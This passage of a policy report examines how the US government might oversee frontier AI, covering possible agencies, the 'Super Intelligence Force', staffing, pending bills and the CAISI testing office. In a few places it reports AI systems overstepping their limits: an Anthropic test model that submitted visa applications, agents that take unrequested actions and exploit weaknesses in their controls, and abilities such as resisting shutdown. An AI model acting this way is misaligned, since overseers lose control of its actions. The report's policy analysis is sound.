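- Fines: since a 2024 ruling on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), companies can insist on a jury trial for some penalties that agencies used to impose themselves. An AI regulator might have to sue in federal court each time.

A carefully written law would probably survive these objections, but a judge could do almost as much damage by suspending a rule for a year during the case as by striking it down.

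### Four designs for the institution

Expanding an office in the Commerce Department would be quickest, because work could start without waiting for a new headquarters. Fist and colleagues want the department to lead on frontier AI, and they want its testing office, CAISI, to grow to at least 184 people with a budget of $84 million a year. Commerce also houses BIS and the government's main semiconductor specialists. Other agencies would keep their own subjects: the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA would handle hacking, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention biological threats, and the Treasury financial risks. But Commerce exists to promote American business, and the same secretary would oversee both the sale of chips and the limits on their use.

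The Energy Department's national laboratories have supercomputers, staff with security clearances and long experience of handling nuclear secrets. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would give the department 90 days to start a testing programme for advanced AI. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. They could not release a model without complying, and violations would bring a fine of at least $1 million a day.

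The bill is weaker than these penalties suggest. Developers must take part in the testing but don't have to pass, so a company could cooperate fully, fail every test and still release its model. The bill also leaves developers free to use the model internally. Its operative sections set aside no money, though a collection of model weights from every leading developer would attract the world's best spies. The programme would mainly produce evidence. Within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, covering possible licences, monitoring of chips and cloud computing, and a new agency if necessary. It would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

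The Energy Department has a conflict of interest too, because it leads the Genesis Mission to speed up science with AI. The U.S. Senate version of Sanders's bill for a data centre moratorium would also require the department to publish detailed quarterly reports on every AI data centre.

An independent commission could keep the regulation of AI separate from its promotion. Several commissioners from both parties would serve fixed, overlapping terms, so a newly elected president could not replace them all at once. Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1974 partly because the old Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. But commissions tend to decide slowly, and their independence is no longer secure. President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner in June 2025, and the Supreme Court has let him remove members of other independent boards while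 they challenged their dismissals.

The Sanders–Casar bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, with advice from a board of independent experts. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. No one knows how to remove such abilities reliably or confirm that every copy of a model is gone, so these duties would require scientific advances as well as more staff.

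A cabinet department has the most prestige but the least independence from the president, who chooses its secretary and can dismiss them at will. It also takes time to build. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of the law that created it in 2002, but only by absorbing 22 existing bodies, and it then spent years getting them to work together. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a slow start would prolong the pause on advanced AI. The idea has little support so far. AIP's *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), an entry in a tracker of science bills, lists no co-sponsors for a separate House proposal introduced in June.

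The Commerce Department is the best agency to do the monitoring, and the Energy Department's laboratories are the obvious place for classified tests. It is harder to decide who should hold the power to refuse or cap training, because both departments also promote the industry. A commission seems the least bad choice, even if its members have only weak protection against dismissal, because a president would at least have to remove them in public.

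### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump has chosen coordination over a new regulator. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force, named with his preferred term for AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the SEC. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, and the administration does not present the group as a conventional regulator.

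The Force adopted its charter on 15 October. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the charter calls for a review of how companies report breaches and other incidents to the government, and for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing legal powers. The group has 120 days, which would end on 12 February 2027 if the count began when the charter was adopted. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and "model control and accountability". Michael is to build a system for companies to give early warning of incidents. Members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting.

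The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders announced no penalty, but warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action.

The Justice Department has since set up its own task force, announced on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend enforcement priorities and act as the department's contact with Clayton's group. Prosecutors should, at its request, notify it before they open an investigation or seek charges. This could prevent two offices from pursuing the same company in conflicting ways, but it also gives a company with political connections in Washington a single office to pressure.

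On 3 December members of the Force met the six companies that signed the September accord. CNA reports that the companies agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. By the end of December they are to announce how those controls will stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Both dates fall before the Force's report, so the companies will have chosen their controls before the government says what it considers adequate.

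The accord leaves room for stronger measures, stating that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, also report that Trump suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee the whole effort. Ten people could read the companies' reports and ask good questions, but they could not inspect 200 data centres. The Force's four leaders also all have other full-time jobs.

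### Hiring, pay and turnover

Most federal employees cannot earn a salary much above $197,000, while leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that, often with most of it in shares. Congress could exempt an AI regulator from the limit, as it did for the SEC and the main banking agencies. Paying 40 safety-case examiners an extra $500,000 each would cost only $20 million a year. Other officials would resent the higher pay, and Congress may balk at paying an examiner more than the president.

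Short-term service is cheaper. Kupor's office launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring about 1,000 technologists into government for two years. But an examiner who waits six months for a security clearance and spends three more learning the job would have only 15 months left for full work. The agency could reduce that loss by starting recruits on unclassified models while they wait, and by keeping a permanent core of staff who remember why earlier cases went wrong.

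People also move quickly between the regulators, the companies and the groups that advise them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on California's AI law, lists 13 writers and five advisers. By publication, one of them had moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the state office that receives companies' incident reports. These moves were not improper, and the state office gained someone who knows the law well. But an examiner who hopes to join OpenAI next year has a reason to be lenient with it. A waiting period before officials can join a company they regulated would help, but a long one would deter the people the agency needs. Requiring officials to sell their shares and stay out of cases involving a recent employer is easier to defend.

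### Political interference

Export controls have shown how personal and political ties can undermine trust in a regulator. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, according to Lau and colleagues. In November President Trump personally lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nobody has proved that the holdings or the lobbying changed a licensing decision. But a company refused permission to train a model could reasonably wonder whether a rival had better connections, and it would be hard to convince the public that the rival had earned its permission.

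Congress could require officials to publish their contacts with companies, give written reasons for their decisions and sell any shares in the industry. An inspector general could check the records. These measures work slowly and mostly after the fact, which may be too late to affect a 100-day training run. A cap written into the statute would be less exposed to industry influence because it would leave officials fewer decisions to make.

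### Relying on what companies choose to tell

Even a regulator with good staff and honest leaders would know less about a model than the company that built it. Ziosi describes California's answer as "trust but verify", meaning that companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the claims. Checking the claims takes most of the skill, and a state with no one able to challenge a 200-page safety report can only trust the company that wrote it.

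Several federal bills would give the government more evidence. Fist and colleagues write that the FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover models that never leave the company, including one that showed, unprompted, that it could speed up AI research. Both bills would still rely on companies to notice and report problems.

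Other sources are harder for the company to control. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report dangers or violations. Fist and colleagues also want government staff to work inside the leading companies, as NRC inspectors do at nuclear plants. These staff could hear about an experiment before anyone decided whether it counted as an incident. They would do little good if the companies chose what they could see, so a statute would have to guarantee them access to internal records, computing logs and researchers.

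## What role CAISI could play

CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has worked on measurement for more than a century. Companies give CAISI their models voluntarily, and it cannot require them to change anything. Most compute controls would need CAISI's skills, but they would also need powers and staff that it has never had.

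### A testing office with several names

The Biden administration created CAISI as the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with it in 2024, and NIST said at the time that the institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies' models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and made it the industry's main point of contact in the government. At an awards ceremony in late May, he had said that companies would have somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, but "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

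CAISI changed its name again in the autumn of 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The main bills in Congress about the center still use the initials CAISI.

NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists CAISI's current duties. The center leads unclassified tests of dangerous AI abilities, helps companies write voluntary standards, and checks foreign models for backdoors. It also represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The tests are meant to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. The page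 does not mention automated AI research, the risk that most worries many supporters of a slowdown.

CAISI has done some work on AI systems that escape control. In October it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices cover incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. Under the practices, companies should assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their controls, and should be able to shut an agent down quickly.

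### What happens in an evaluation

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that month, bringing the number of participating developers to five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the agreements.

The developer gives CAISI access to the model, often with its safeguards weakened or removed. A model that refuses questions about pathogens may still be able to answer them in detail, and someone who stole its weights could train it to stop refusing. CAISI's staff then test what the model can do. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow classified tests. Afterward, CAISI gives its findings to the developer, which has no duty to fix the problems and can release the model unchanged.

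CAISI can test a model without permission if its weights are public. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished assessing it 22 days later. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's general abilities roughly matched those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and that its hacking abilities matched those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. GLM-5.2 would help users develop cyberattacks, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison. It seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open models, but anyone running it on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

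CAISI rates models on a common scale, where a 400-point gain means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half the tasks, a model rated 400 points higher should solve about 91% of them. This lets officials compare models from different companies without relying on the tests each company chooses.

Agents are harder to assess than models that only answer questions. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that testers used to look only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. Testers can miss a serious mistake along the way unless they check every step. There is still no standard way to do this, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

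### Ten million dollars and a loan

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, for a total of about $15 million this year. Transformer reports that the UK AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at an eighth of the UK institute's, probably because it leaves out the loan.

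CAISI does not seem to publish a head count, but judging by the comparison, it probably has a few dozen staff. At $350,000 per employee, the rate used earlier for a larger regulator, $15 million would pay for 43 people and leave nothing for computers.

CAISI's staff are well regarded and include Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning language models with human intentions. But according to Transformer, the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their newest models this summer listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported other weaknesses privately. Still, the British institute clearly gets useful access, though it has no power to demand it.

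The Institute for Progress's plan would give CAISI 184 people and $84 million a year, roughly the budget of its British counterpart. That is about $457,000 per person, which leaves some room for computing and higher pay. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that CAISI could use more money.

### How the White House took over

CAISI's main problem in 2026 was leadership turnover, not money. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards that company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

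The June executive order told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design a classified test for frontier models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Some officials complained that CAISI was already doing this work. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others then told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models but played only a marginal part in the decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6.

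The halt was not complete, since the GLM-5.2 assessment appeared in July. But GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model, and officials may be more willing to publish a rival's weaknesses than an American company's. CAISI's web page still featured the assessment as news in late November.

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help run CAISI. By November CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press. Trump then replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. It is unclear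 whether she took over his role in running CAISI.

Supporters of the move argue that CAISI will have more influence, and perhaps more money, if it is closer to the president. That is plausible, since the officials who decided on Mythos largely bypassed CAISI. Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Outsiders cannot tell which is happening, because the government's testing framework is still secret. In November the administration refused to give the framework's main documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

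### Three bills, three different offices

CAISI exists only because successive administrations chose to keep it. Congress has considered several ways to give it a legal basis.

| Bill | CAISI's position | Yearly funding for CAISI | Power over American developers | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | In law, within NIST | $20 million | None; testing stays voluntary | Passed committee unanimously; no floor vote by mid-September |
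| Draft Great American AI Act | In law, elsewhere in the Commerce Department | $100 million | Licenses the private auditors that the largest developers must use | Sponsors split it into smaller bills |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Unclear; a new under secretary for AI security would license auditors | No figure reported | The commerce secretary could suspend development in an emergency | Introduced in July; being rewritten |

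H.R. 9363 would mostly protect what CAISI does now. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs about $100 million a year, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount, and House rules stopped the committee from going above $20 million. The section that establishes CAISI would expire five years after becoming law, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, although the bill is often described as making CAISI permanent. Congress would still have to approve the funding each year. The bill's most important provision may be a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and have more authority.

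The Great American AI Act would go much further. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published it as a 269-page draft in June. The largest developers would have to have two outside audits a year and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Most Democrats disliked a clause that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors divided most of the draft into 11 bills and put the safety rules in the separate FRONTIER Act.

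Only the FRONTIER Act would let the government directly restrain a developer. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Private auditors would do the routine work. The strictest audits would apply only to companies that had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years.

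In November Trahan was rewriting the bill, possibly without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Lau and colleagues report that her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Those requirements would bring the bill much closer to addressing the concerns behind proposals to cap research compute. If these bills lapse in early January, their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Trahan's party will control.

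### Five jobs CAISI might do

| Job | What CAISI already has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Skilled testers and access to unreleased models | A right to be heard, freedom to publish and a permanent director |
| Keeper of compute reports | People who can understand them | Power to demand reports and investigate false ones |
| Setter of thresholds | A common scale for comparing models | Reliable compute figures and authority to change the number |
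| Licensing body | Methods for testing models | Enough examiners, an appeals process and power to refuse |
| Enforcer of caps | Tests that could show when a cap needs changing | Inspectors, investigators and power to stop a run |

An advisory role for CAISI would require the smallest change. Congress could require officials to consult CAISI before they restrict or approve a model, and to explain in writing if they disagree with its advice. Aviation has a precedent in the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but cannot regulate airlines. The transportation secretary must respond to the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days, but for an AI release, officials would need to respond to CAISI within days. CAISI would also need the right to publish at least a summary of its advice, since officials could otherwise ignore it without the public knowing.

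Reading compute reports would take few people. If 15 companies each reported every quarter and two analysts spent a week on each report, the work would total 120 analyst-weeks a year, enough for about three people. Getting reports from companies that would prefer not to send them would be harder. BIS, the export-control agency, has experience with compulsory surveys and has investigators who can follow up. It could collect the reports and check them against suppliers' records, while CAISI explained what the training runs were likely to produce.

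CAISI is better suited to setting thresholds. If it knew how much compute each model had used, it could track how quickly the compute needed for a given ability was falling and recommend a new threshold every year. At present it can measure the abilities but relies on estimates or voluntary disclosures for the compute, so this job depends on the previous one. Congress would also have to delegate the decision to CAISI, because under the June order the NSA's director decides which models are advanced enough to count.

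CAISI could probably manage the larger job of licensing private auditors. It could publish methods, check auditors' work on a sample of models and withdraw bad auditors' licences. But if only a few firms qualified, developers might wait months for an audit. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary by Amuse on X that is critical of heavy regulation, warns that such a shortage could work like a ban. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors study the market every year, which would reveal a shortage but not fix it. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, instead proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. That would make auditors less financially dependent on the companies they judge, without adding to CAISI's work.

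Licensing models directly would be much harder. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government itself to review the most advanced models because he thinks private audits are not enough. By the earlier estimate, judging safety cases would take 33 to 98 examiners. At the Institute for Progress's cost per person, hiring 33 would use up CAISI's entire budget for this year, and hiring 98 would cost about $45 million. CAISI has averaged about two evaluations a month since its first agreements, while projections imply about five new models a month above 10^26 FLOP by the end of the decade. Each licensing decision would also take more work than a voluntary test because it would have to hold up on appeal.

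Enforcing caps is the role that suits CAISI least. Inspections and enforcement might take about 205 people, more than the Institute for Progress wants for the whole of CAISI, and few of them would need to know how to test a model. BIS's existing work is closer to this than CAISI's is. CAISI could tell BIS when a model trained below the cap turns out to be dangerous.

### Can one office promote AI and restrain it?

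CAISI's duties already conflict. If it recommended a federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP because smaller models had become dangerous, it would be awkward for it to tell the European Union that the same threshold needlessly burdened American companies. Because the Commerce Department's main mission is to promote growth, some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense Department, according to Transformer.

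Those who would keep CAISI in the Commerce Department can argue that careful testing mostly helps the industry commercially. Five Democratic senators wrote in an August letter that unpredictable restrictions on American models encourage customers to choose Chinese ones, and asked for a public process set out in law (MeriTalk, *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). A respected test could reassure buyers of AI models, as crash tests reassure car buyers.

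Testing AI and promoting it are compatible when a test leads to a quick repair, but they conflict when a test suggests that a company should delay a profitable model for six months or stop training the next one. David Sacks has already warned that overzealous testing could slow releases. Because CAISI works for the commerce secretary, who is responsible for promoting American AI, it would be under pressure to find a reason not to delay a model.

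Moving CAISI to another department would not remove that pressure, since the Energy Department also promotes AI and every cabinet secretary answers to the president. Splitting the work would help more. CAISI could measure the danger and publish its findings, while a separate commission decided whether to refuse a licence or lower a cap. CAISI should also hand the job of lobbying foreign governments to the State Department or Commerce's trade officials.

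### Would developers still cooperate?

Companies now show CAISI unreleased models without their safeguards. If a bad test result could block a launch, they would have reason to share less, wait until the last moment and bring lawyers to every meeting. A law can compel a company to hand over a model, but it is much harder to compel engineers to mention odd behavior they have noticed in it.

American aviation dealt with a similar problem by separating reporting from enforcement. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licences, so they now report them confidentially to a system run by NASA. CAISI could likewise keep its research tests separate from any licensing tests, and Congress could bar regulators from using the research findings to punish a company.

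The present arrangement is voluntary, but it protects companies less than that suggests. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced it offline, so developers already have to consider what officials might do after a test. The largest developers have not treated more authority for CAISI as a threat. In June, OpenAI asked for CAISI to get more resources and responsibilities, and its lobbyists have supported regulatory parts of the FRONTIER Act. Large developers may prefer one predictable federal tester to several rival agencies and fifty states.

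Companies would therefore probably keep cooperating with CAISI under a licensing law, though they might become more guarded. The confidential channel would need an exception for immediate danger, since CAISI could hardly keep the result from the regulator if it found that a model could disable a power grid. The exception would have to be narrow and written down in advance. If officials could invoke it whenever they liked, companies would treat every research test as a licensing test.
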